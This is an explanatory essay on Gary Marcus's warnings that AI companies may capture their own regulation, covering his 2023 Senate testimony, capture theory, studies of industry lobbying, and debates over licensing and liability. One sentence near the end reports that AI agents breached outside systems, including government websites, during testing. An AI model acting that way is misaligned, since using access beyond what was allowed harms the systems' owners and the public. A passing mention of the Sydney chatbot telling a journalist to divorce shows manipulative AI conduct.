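# Gary Marcus's warnings that AI companies will capture their own regulation

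## What Marcus told the Senate in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Gary Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee and warned that the rules governments write for AI may end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of how companies currently build AI. He has founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. For about a decade he wrote mostly about the technical weaknesses of AI systems, then turned to policy in early 2023. The warning he gave the Senate recurs in his policy work.

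Economists and political scientists call this outcome regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or a set of rules comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the standard reference, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit.

Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. He listed four things a politically influential industry might ask the state for: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Control over entry is the one that matters for AI. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a license that newcomers can't get keeps the gains with the large companies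 already in the market. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because no single voter gains much from studying trucking certificates. A trucking company gains a great deal and can offer politicians campaign money in return.

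The theory has well-known weaknesses. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, and that political scientists and historians had described the pattern before him. They also think "as a rule" is an overstatement. Businesses often fight costly regulation and lose, and within about a decade of the paper the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that industries use regulation to keep rivals out. Stigler's evidence was also thin. He found that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railroads had pushed for tight limits wherever trucks competed with them most. But the states with longer hauls may have had fewer people, so that a heavy truck endangered fewer of them.

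In 2014, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss proposed a stricter definition of capture, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Regulation must turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's "consistently or repeatedly," and must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Under this definition, a rule that happens to suit big companies is not in itself proof of capture. Carpenter later wrote in ProMarket that capture ranges from weak to strong. Marcus left out the condition about intent when he described capture to the senators.

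### The hearing

The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law met less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Justin Hendrix published a rush version of the session, *Transcript* (2023), on the website Tech Policy Press the day of the hearing and told readers to check quotations against the video. The official text is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The two texts differ mostly in small slips. For example, the rush version has "Emissions drift" where Marcus said "Missions drift."

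Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He and his colleagues repeatedly brought up social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Both the senators and the companies were unusually friendly to regulation. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to plead for it.

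Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. He later also suggested independent audits, by people the developer does not control, and a new agency that could revoke licenses.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted what her company calls precision regulation, which means rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, rather than for the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether the country needed a new agency, she answered "I don't think so." She later softened when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency alongside the existing ones, replying "Oh, absolutely."

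Marcus's main requests were that independent scientists examine AI systems before companies release them widely, in something like a clinical trial, and that the government create a new federal body, probably at Cabinet level. He thought the risks were too many and the field was moving too fast for existing agencies to keep up alongside their other work. He also hoped for an international organization. A few days later, he told TechCrunch it bothered him that any company could decide at any time to release a product to 100 million customers with no supervision from government or science.

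Marcus and Altman agreed on the main institutional question, which was whether to create an agency. When Graham asked each witness in turn, Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic and Marcus said "Absolutely," so only IBM did not support the idea. This may surprise readers who know Marcus only from his later writing about OpenAI.

### The case against "trust us"

Marcus agreed with Altman about the agency but distrusted the companies it would oversee. He told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us.'" He argued against trusting them because of the amounts of money at stake and because missions tend to drift.

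Marcus cited OpenAI as an example of drift. In its original mission statement, the company promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Seven years later, Marcus said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a contest between search engines that routinely made things up. He said the contest had pushed Alphabet, Google's parent company, to rush out products and give safety less weight.

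Altman had described OpenAI differently a few minutes earlier. He said that a nonprofit governed the company and that its charter committed it to safety and to spreading the benefits of AI widely. He later told Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana that he held no equity in OpenAI.

Near the end of the session, Booker asked about corporate concentration, and Marcus answered with the example of a chatbot Microsoft had released in February 2023. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, advised the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Marcus said that he would have withdrawn it temporarily. Microsoft didn't, and he described that as his wake-up call, when he stopped writing mainly about technical questions. Even if a company is a nonprofit and its head has good values, he said, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them."

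Marcus's description of OpenAI as "beholden" to Microsoft was loose. Microsoft had backed OpenAI but not bought it, and Marcus offered little support for his reading beyond the search race. Even without that claim, a mission statement doesn't bind whoever pays for the computers, and a regulator that relies on one is relying on something the company can change. This argument is about incentives, so it holds even if everyone at OpenAI is sincere.

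Marcus's written statement, which the committee printed with the record, is sharper than the one he read aloud. In it, he wrote, "We have to stop letting them set all the rules." He also wrote that OpenAI had endorsed the idea of independent audits but, to his knowledge, had not undergone one.

Neither passage is in the spoken statement. Both are missing from the rush transcript, the official record, and the text of the speech published in TIME as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech* (Marcus, 2023), so a transcriber's slip can't explain the gap. Opening statements are short, and Marcus may have cut the passages for time. The closest remark in the speech is that those who choose the data "will make the rules," but he was not talking about legislation there. He was talking about how training data shapes what chatbots tell people, and so influences public opinion.

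The missing passage on audits is the greater loss, because it would have directly contradicted Altman's testimony. Altman, who spoke first, said that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits." Both men may have been right, as each understood the terms. Experts whom a company invites to probe a model are external, but they are not independent in the sense Marcus wanted if the company picks them and decides what they may see. No senator asked Altman who had done the auditing, and Marcus did not bring it up. After calling for scientists to evaluate products before release, Marcus did add a friendly remark that is not in the TIME text, "I'm glad that Sam mentioned that."

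### The exchange with Senator Welch

Regulatory capture came up by name when Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, questioned the witnesses at the end of the first round. Welch had already concluded that Congress could not keep pace with technology and that the country needed an agency, and he wanted to know what could go wrong with one.

Altman warned that an agency might slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead, and that it might burden the wrong companies. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that lawmakers should avoid requirements that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He added that past regulation had clearly imposed such requirements.

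Marcus spoke next. "The other obvious peril is regulatory capture," he said. He warned that government might appear to act while doing something "more like greenwashing," in which companies advertise environmental virtues they don't have. Nothing would really change, except that the rules would be so burdensome that only big players could comply. He then said "I fully agree with everything that Mr. Altman said" and asked to add capture to the list.

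Marcus was describing two separate failures in that sentence. A rule can fail to protect the public without keeping anyone out of the market. Even an effective rule can be an entry barrier (a requirement that established firms can meet and newcomers cannot) if complying costs more than a startup can pay. Marcus worried about getting both failures at once, through paperwork that would exclude small firms without making anyone safer. The exclusion is Stigler's control over entry, which Altman had described a minute earlier without calling it capture. Marcus added the name and the idea of regulation as theater.

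Marcus did not say who would be to blame, and neither did Altman in his version. Marcus said that "we" make it appear that we are doing something and that we put on too much burden. In a Senate hearing, "we" most naturally means the government and those advising it. His sentence does not mention companies lobbying for the burden or drafting the rule, so by Carpenter and Moss's definition he described the result of capture but not its cause.

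Montgomery added that talk of a future agency might distract from holding companies responsible for harm they were already causing. Blumenthal then extended Marcus's point to monopoly, warning of rules that let "the big guys" get bigger and push out competitors. He also warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the panel, said a little later that agencies usually end up controlled by those they regulate.

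The record doesn't show Marcus confronting Altman, though it is easy to remember the exchange that way, partly because of what Marcus has written since. He never said that Altman was seeking capture, he endorsed Altman's whole answer, and before the session ended he had vouched for Altman's sincerity about the risks. The two transcripts of the exchange match almost word for word, so it doesn't matter which one is used. His written line about letting companies "set all the rules" shows that he was thinking about their influence that day, but it criticizes the industry in general.

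Others linked the risk of capture to Altman more directly. Kennedy had asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to send the names of people who would be qualified. In WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus wondered whether it still counts as capture if the government simply hands over control. *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), a summary published by the think tank Brookings the day after the hearing, discussed audits, licensing and a new agency but did not mention capture.

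In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the hearing had felt at the time like the highlight of his life. In an essay from the weeks after the hearing, he recalled being amazed when Altman broke in to support his call for global governance of AI, and pleased at how quickly governments were taking up the idea. But he wrote that he was still "really, really worried" about regulatory capture.

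## How Marcus says companies come to shape their own rules

In a June 2023 Substack essay, *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus defined regulatory capture as "governments making rules that entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity." Incumbents are the large companies already established in a market. He thought the public was unlikely to get the right rules if those companies wrote them without outside input.

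Marcus makes the same argument in the essay, in a talk he gave to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on the same day, and in *Taming Silicon Valley*, the book he published with MIT Press in September 2024, though he never set out its steps as a list. AI companies have money, technical staff and information that governments lack. Officials want those things, so they meet the executives. They rarely invite independent scientists, so nobody at the meetings challenges the companies' account of the technology, and the resulting rules suit the companies.

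Nobody in this story has to be lying. Marcus still believed that Altman was at least partly sincere, but wrote that it didn't matter, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could race ahead with OpenAI's models whatever Altman wanted. (Marcus admitted that he was relying on rumor about how much access Microsoft had.)

### What companies bring

The most obvious way companies shape their own rules is by spending money on lobbying. Major technology firms, including Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, spent $260 million on federal lobbying from 2020 through 2024, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One in Tech Policy Press' *The tech money machine*. They employed nearly 500 lobbyists over three Congresses, about one for every two members. These totals include social media companies such as Snap, so they reflect the industry's lobbying overall rather than its lobbying on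 AI.

Marcus thinks campaign money matters too. He writes in his book that "we can't count on governments driven by campaign finance contributions to push back," a line quoted in The New York Review of Books. In a podcast interview that IVN summarized in *Gary Marcus on AI Regulation* (2024), he said that members of Congress had largely failed to act because they feared that taking a stand would hurt them in an election, especially with donors.

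Marcus argues that a company can also have influence because of money it hasn't made yet. He wrote in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), a book extract published by Fortune, that governments don't dare interfere with anything that looks likely to make a lot of money in the future. OpenAI had never turned a profit when he wrote that, yet investors valued it at $86 billion. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that promises had become a "free currency" in the industry because nobody holds the people who make them accountable.

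This part of Marcus's diagnosis relied on his technical view that companies were overselling systems that couldn't reason reliably. AI systems have since become far more capable, and that view has held up poorly. But his argument about influence doesn't depend on it, because a company with a powerful product has at least as much to offer a government as a company with an overhyped one.

Companies can also shape their own rules because they know more than their regulators. When Marcus wrote the June 2023 essay, Microsoft was declaring that transparency and safety were key, while its Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Outside scientists didn't know how GPT-4 worked or what data OpenAI had trained it on. An official who wanted to check Microsoft's claim would have had to ask Microsoft or OpenAI. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes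 quickly, where the industry knows much more than its regulator and where a few firms hold most of the resources, and AI fits all three conditions.

### Who gets a meeting

In *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, an essay he wrote as he finished the book in 2024, Marcus said he began to lose faith in Washington in May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and, briefly, President Biden met the heads of technology companies at the White House. He saw no skeptical scientists among the attendees. That September Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed-door AI meeting. Marcus recognized one independent scientist on the guest list, the Berkeley doctoral student Deb Raji, and nobody who had spent decades on the technical side of AI. He complained that politicians were treating the executives "as rock stars." By his count, Schumer had held about nine such meetings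 without bringing any AI bill to the Senate floor.

He also blamed the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the industry it oversees. A friend with good connections in Washington told him that everyone who planned to leave after the 2024 election wanted a job at an AI company. Government pays badly, and even officials without an offer can find it awkward to be hard on a company that might soon hire them. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books pointed to a related practice, reported by Politico, in which a group backed by Silicon Valley billionaires paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

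It is less clear that the meetings changed anything. When the government announced a new AI commission made up largely of technology executives, Marcus called it "basically" regulatory capture all over again, but the executives' presence doesn't show that they shaped any rules. In the same essay, he credited the White House with doing everything in its power through Biden's executive order on AI. The same White House had hosted the executives a few months earlier, so access evidently didn't determine the outcome in that case. His complaint about Schumer is better supported, because the outcome he feared, no legislation, did follow. The closed meetings may not be the reason, however, since Congress fails to pass most bills anyway.

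### Public persuasion

Much of the material the book adds is about how companies influence voters and journalists rather than officials. In the Fortune extract, Marcus described several persuasion tactics that he thought made regulation less likely. Companies and investors warn that China will get the next model first, which makes any delay look dangerous. They talk about AI that might kill everyone, which in his view makes the product sound powerful and draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation and voice-cloning fraud. They also play down those harms. In May 2023 Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, argued that governments should wait for "at least a little bit of harm" before regulating. Marcus compared this to cigarette manufacturers asking for better studies.

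These habits all leave people outside the company to bear the harm its products cause. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to stage a fake kidnapping, the family suffers the harm, not the developer. Economists call this a negative externality, and a company has a financial reason to keep it that way.

Marcus's argument is weaker when he infers motives from warnings about extinction. He told Hendrix that he didn't know what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believed about extinction, only that such talk gave the impression of a distraction, but a sincere warning would look the same from outside. People in the industry also disagreed about the risk. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was dismissing dangers while executives at other companies signed a letter about extinction.

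Marcus attacks the claim that regulation stifles innovation more often than any other. He called it a "lie" in The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*, and pointed out that large drug companies didn't give up because the United States has a Food and Drug Administration. He used a comparison to airplanes to dispute it again in an October 2025 talk that Zuckerman (2025) wrote up in *Govern or be governed*. The drug comparison answers only part of the worry, because large drug companies would also survive, and might do very well, under rules that kept small ones out.

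### Rules that are too costly and rules that are too weak

The June 2023 definition combines the same two failures as Marcus's answer to Senator Welch: rules so costly that only large firms can comply, and rules so weak that nothing changes. He mentioned both again at the IMF.

His slides for that talk, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, include the line "Beware the nightmare: regulatory capture" and end with two imagined histories of the 2020s. In the good one, governments set up a global AI agency in 2023 and regulate thoughtfully. New companies and technology appear in 2025, and by the end of the decade AI is helping with climate change, medicine and care for the elderly. In the bleak one, people who worry about different risks can't agree, and Congress gives up in 2023. From 2025 a few companies become more powerful than states, "shutting out all competition with ill-conceived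 regulation of their own devising." Weaponized AI, mass unemployment and civil wars follow by 2029.

The dates in the bleak history were illustrations rather than forecasts, but the order of events is still odd. Congress abandons regulation, and two years later regulation keeps competitors out. That could happen if companies filled the gap with their own rules, but Marcus leaves out that step, and having no regulation works quite differently from having regulation that excludes competitors.

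Costly rules can favor large companies over small ones. Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to run tests and file reports that cost $2 million a year. A firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02%. The large firm could reasonably welcome a rule that costs it almost nothing and stops a rival from starting. The burden is uneven because the cost is fixed, whereas a charge of 1% of revenue would take the same share from both firms.

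A weak rule, such as a voluntary pledge or a law that asks companies to do what they already do, costs a startup nothing and changes nothing for a large firm. This is close to what Marcus means by self-regulation, which he thinks the industry really wants.

Fixing either problem can make the other worse. In the same invented example, suppose lawmakers scale back the tests to $100,000 to help the startup. The startup now spends 1% of its revenue, which it can probably manage, but the firm with $10 billion in revenue also has to run only the reduced tests. If lawmakers instead require thorough tests costing $10 million, the large firm spends 0.1% of its revenue and the startup spends all of its revenue. Exempting small firms helps, but a small firm can also release a harmful system, and every company near the cutoff then has a reason to lobby over where it is set.

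The conflict also lets large firms that want weak rules claim to be defending startups. In the Fortune extract, Marcus accused opponents of regulation of falsely portraying any rule as too expensive for small companies. He quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the idea that only giants can comply "sheer drivel," since sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies and still open in the tens of thousands every year. But Marcus had told the Senate that burdensome rules might drive out all but the big players. He can hold both views because some rules are cheaper to follow than others. Russell's comparison shows that small businesses can live with plenty of regulation, but not that a startup could afford any particular test of an AI model.

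Over time Marcus came to write mostly about weak regulation. In *Crisis point in AI?*, written during the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, he described capture as governments doing the bidding of those they should govern, and he feared the loss of enforceable rules. When Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at the time of the 2025 Paris AI summit, Marcus replied in *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley is rapidly becoming our reality* that the United States had almost no AI regulation. He summarized the book's premise there as governments being too close to the companies, with "little or no regulation" as the result, and no longer mentioned barriers to entry.

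### What reviewers said

Reviewers were mostly kind to *Taming Silicon Valley*. The New York Review of Books called it a "short but mighty broadside," and Publishers Weekly called it a "discerning treatise." Penguin Random House's sales page for the book quotes more praise, including Politico's phrase "sweeping polemic," which is probably the most accurate description.

The most relevant objection came from Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, in his Washington Free Beacon review, *AI in the Crosshairs*. Marcus faults the companies for wanting voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. Rosen replied that the AI giants mostly seek regulation, to "lock in their primacy" and hold off smaller competitors. Marcus had given the same warning about entry barriers in 2023, and Rosen used it to criticize his 2024 book. Rosen gave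 no evidence for the claim in the review, but he identified a real gap in Marcus's later work, whose readers could forget that a company might want a strict rule. Rosen's alternative was enforceable guidelines from industry associations, which Marcus would regard as letting the companies police themselves.

Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, raised a different objection. He thought that the kind of regulation Marcus wants would in practice serve those already in power, and that Marcus had ignored how little most people care. They pirate software, he argued, give up their privacy for convenience and rarely hear about AI in an election campaign. This indifference matters because Marcus relies on public pressure to overcome the companies' money. Polls seem to suggest that people do care. The New York Review of Books cites an Ipsos survey in which more than 70% of Americans favored standards to test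 and ensure AI safety. But people may want regulation and still not vote on it, much as Stigler's voters never looked into trucking certificates.

### What researchers have found

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues, of RAND and Harvard, held 17 anonymous interviews about how companies influence AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they spoke with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups who work on AI policy, most of them in the United States. They contacted nobody who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most. Two of the researchers then sorted the transcripts independently.

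| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda: which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information, for instance about training data | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
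| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Much of this fits what Marcus describes. Interviewees brought up the race with China, the secrecy around GPT-4 and officials who like to be near a "cool tech CEO." A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else involved. Donations came up less than Marcus's account would suggest, and the experts disagreed about how much the revolving door had mattered so far.

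Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those three were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs." Training is the computation that produces a model, and the hypothetical $2 million compliance cost is 0.2% of a $1 billion training run. At the frontier, the cost of computing keeps newcomers out long before the cost of compliance does, but this reasoning doesn't extend to smaller developers. The former staffer thought that large companies might also want to write their existing practices into law, so that competitors had to match them.

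The study differs from Marcus on one point. He was using the word "capture" freely at about the time of the study, but most of the interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was.

The 17 experts can't represent the whole field, because the researchers chose them partly for convenience. The researchers also excluded current AI company staff, who were best placed to know what companies intended, and asked only about harmful influence. The count of 15 out of 17 therefore shows that these experts had agenda-setting in mind, but not that agenda-setting changed a law.

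Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and six colleagues studied news reports instead. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms in five groups, from lobbying and private meetings to hype and disregard for existing law. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters, published around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. The most common groups were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and the evasion or strained reading of laws such as those on copyright and privacy. The most common justification, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, which supports Marcus's decision to target that argument.

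The counts depend heavily on who reads the articles and which articles are chosen. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The counts leave out any private meeting that no reporter hears about. The list of mechanisms is also broad. It includes governments "adopting industry framing," which an official might do out of honest agreement, and breaches of copyright law, which are misconduct but don't by themselves make a regulator serve the industry.

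Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes, although they call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Interviews and press reports can establish that companies lobbied and that a weak rule followed, but not what the government would have done without the lobbying. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said this is hard to determine because companies often find and support people who already agree with them, rather than paying anyone to change their mind.

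## Marcus's remedies, and whether a regulator can stay independent

Marcus's main remedy for the influence of AI companies is a new regulator. This is an awkward choice for someone worried about capture, because an industry can capture its regulator. His plan has to restrain the companies even when they pressure the people who run the regulator.

Marcus set out parts of the plan in his answers at the 2023 hearing, in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), which he wrote four weeks later, and in *Taming Silicon Valley*.

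### From safety case to recall

A developer that wanted to release an AI system widely would first write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to release. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the safety case should explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. His example was Auto-GPT, which outside developers had built on OpenAI's technology to give an AI system access to the internet and source code. He said an external agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before such a release.

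Scientists from outside the company would then review the safety case. At the hearing, Marcus had compared this step to a clinical trial. In his written replies he also compared it to academic peer review, and said the reviewers must be able to request more data and further safeguards.

A developer that satisfied the reviewers would get a license. Marcus described this license to Hirono as permission that a company earns with its safety case. In his written replies, he also asked for the "licensing and watermarking" of AI systems (a watermark marks a system's output to show where it came from) so that liability can be traced. This second kind of license works like a car's license plate and would not by itself keep a dangerous system off the market.

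After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the agency could order a product's recall. A company can easily recall a chatbot that runs on its own computers by switching it off. But recall hardly works for a model that anyone can download, because the copies would remain, so the agency would have to rely almost entirely on the review before release.

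Liability, a company's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes, would cover harms the agency missed. Marcus wanted companies to be liable for indirect harm too, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots.

Marcus told Hendrix that the book has a longer list of about 11 policies, including tax incentives for socially useful AI and more government research. But he said creating a new agency was the best thing Congress could do. He argued that senators can't write a law for each new model, just as they couldn't study the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy. He didn't expect Congress to create the agency soon, partly because it would take jurisdiction from existing ones.

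### Who would need a license

Altman and Marcus both told the Senate they supported licensing, but Altman would have licensed models above a threshold of computing power or capability, while Marcus would have licensed large-scale releases. Under Marcus's approach, small research deployments would need only something like simple registration.

| Developer | Altman's design | Marcus's design |
| --- | --- | --- |
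| University lab testing a small model on 200 people | No license, perhaps lighter rules | Simple registration |
| Startup testing a very powerful model on 1,000 people for research | License | Simple registration |
| Startup with a modest model and 100 million users | No license, perhaps lighter rules | Full review |
| Large company with a very powerful model and 500 million users | License | Full review |

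Altman's design would make a startup pay for compliance before it had any customers, but only if it built a model near the frontier, where the cost of computing is already the larger obstacle. Marcus's design would make the startup pay once its product became popular, when it would be more likely to have revenue or investors.

Marcus's design could even be harder on incumbents. A company with 500 million users would pass any limit the day it put a new model into its chatbot, so it would need a review before every major launch, while a newcomer could start with fewer users. Marcus suggested something similar at the hearing, saying that a company could release a system to one million or 10 million people and find the problems before it reached 100 million.

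The difficulty comes when a newcomer grows quickly. By one widely cited estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch. A startup that grew as fast might have to turn customers away while it waited for reviewers, and an incumbent with an approved product could take them. The wait could cost the startup more than the review. Marcus also named no exact limit, and the range between 10 million and 100 million users is wide enough for companies to lobby over.

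The number of users is also a poor measure of some dangers, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even with one user. Altman's design handles this better. He told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, although it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets that threshold, so a newcomer might have to pay for testing only to learn that it needed no license.

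An AI regulator could lower the cost for newcomers by waiving fees, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The waiver doesn't cover the clinical trials, which cost far more.

### The case against licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, policy analysts who generally favor light regulation of technology, argued against AI licensing in 2023. Marcus argued against one form of it in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026), an essay for Fortune. He and his co-authors wrote that mandatory approval of frontier models, "as currently floated," would protect the largest developers from competition. They expected only four or five firms to be able to absorb the overhead. The essay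 mentions that Marcus had himself proposed FDA-like vetting to the Senate.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues also objected to mandatory approval because, they argued, most harm from AI comes from how people deploy a model rather than from the decision to release it. They added that users could switch to open-source models beyond the regulator's reach, and that no federal agency could yet evaluate the models it would have to approve. They also criticized the thresholds in SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, because a company just below $500 million in revenue or 10²⁶ computing operations has a reason to stay there whether or not that makes anyone safer.

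They would accept a narrower system that tested models only for help with offensive hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That system is much closer to the capability threshold Altman preferred in 2023 than to Marcus's original plan to weigh the risks and benefits of anything released at large scale.

The essay also praised the voluntary testing agreements that five leading AI companies had made with a federal center, on the grounds that rules should match what an agency can do. This is sensible for a rule that takes effect immediately, but as a general principle it could keep regulation weak. An agency without experts would get only modest duties, which would give Congress little reason to pay for experts.

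It is hard to tell how firmly Marcus holds these views. The essay has three authors, and in *US AI policy is a clumsy mess* he said it was meant to provide a framework rather than favor one bill over another. By the autumn he was again stressing the limits of voluntary measures. He criticized self-regulation in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) and made the same complaint about the White House's safety frameworks in an appearance that Moriarty (2026) covered in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

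In his own writing that September, Marcus also called for a regulator to step in earlier, before the most advanced systems are built. In 2023 he had told Senator Hawley that any moratorium should focus on deployment, and he had wanted research to continue. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposed a bill that would permanently ban superhuman AI and repeated that the country needed an AI agency. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build the most advanced systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient control over them.

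The events of 2026 support the earlier checkpoint. AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A review just before release would have come too late to prevent those breaches. The earlier checkpoint would make entry harder for startups aiming at the frontier, because they would need approval before they had a product to sell. But Aguirre's wording exempts systems well below the frontier.

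### Lawsuits instead of an agency

Hawley had proposed avoiding capture by creating a federal right to sue AI companies, open to individuals and to large groups suing together. The idea is appealing because a company that can win over one agency would find it much harder to win over every judge and jury in the country. After his remark about captured agencies at the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, but that clearer laws would be a good thing.

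Marcus answered that lawsuits would make many lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he thought they would be slower than Congress. "Yes, I do. In some ways," Marcus said. He also said it was unclear how copyright law applied to AI, and that courts had no good way to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation as opposed to a single false statement. He later told Hendrix that defamation law usually asks about intent, which a machine doesn't have.

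Hawley had reasonable replies. The threat of a large lawsuit can change a company's behavior long before a court rules, and Congress can fill gaps in liability law without creating an agency. Marcus's argument is more convincing for harm that money can't repair or that nobody can trace to one company. A voter misled by thousands of fake posts may never learn which model wrote them. A company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

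Legal scholars disagree about how much courts can do. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that liability is the most suitable tool for many AI risks. It was responding to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who worried that judges lack technical expertise and that differing state rules would disadvantage smaller developers. If Frazier is right, liability can also be a barrier to entry. Chinmayi Sharma notes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that people who sue technology companies have had little success.

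Marcus returned to the subject on September 17, 2026, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. In an interview, the investor Joe Lonsdale had attacked regulation but called for holding AI companies liable. David Sacks, another investor and an adviser to President Trump, had shared the interview. Marcus agreed with them about liability but replied that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that the car, drug and finance industries also have government standards, verification, investigation of incidents and liability.

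Marcus went further and wrote that without the right regulation "liability is pointless." This is too strong, because some victims could win under existing law. But regulation does make lawsuits easier to win. A court can measure the company's conduct against a safety standard, and the victim can use mandatory incident reports as evidence.

In the same essay Marcus quoted his 2023 exchange with Hawley at length and welcomed him as a champion of both approaches. By then Hawley was pressing for a vote on an AI bill with Blumenthal, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley called for new AI regulations and promoted a planned bill on liability for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). His support makes an agency more likely, but it doesn't answer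 the objection he raised in 2023. The comparison with aviation doesn't answer it either, because it explains why an industry might need a regulator but not how that regulator stays independent.

### Keeping the agency independent

Blumenthal's warning about an agency without money and scientists also applied to existing regulators. He said one could think of five failures for every success in regulation, and he included the FDA in that remark. A few minutes later, Marcus returned to enforcement and asked for far greater transparency and for officials who could inspect the models and their data and run tests.

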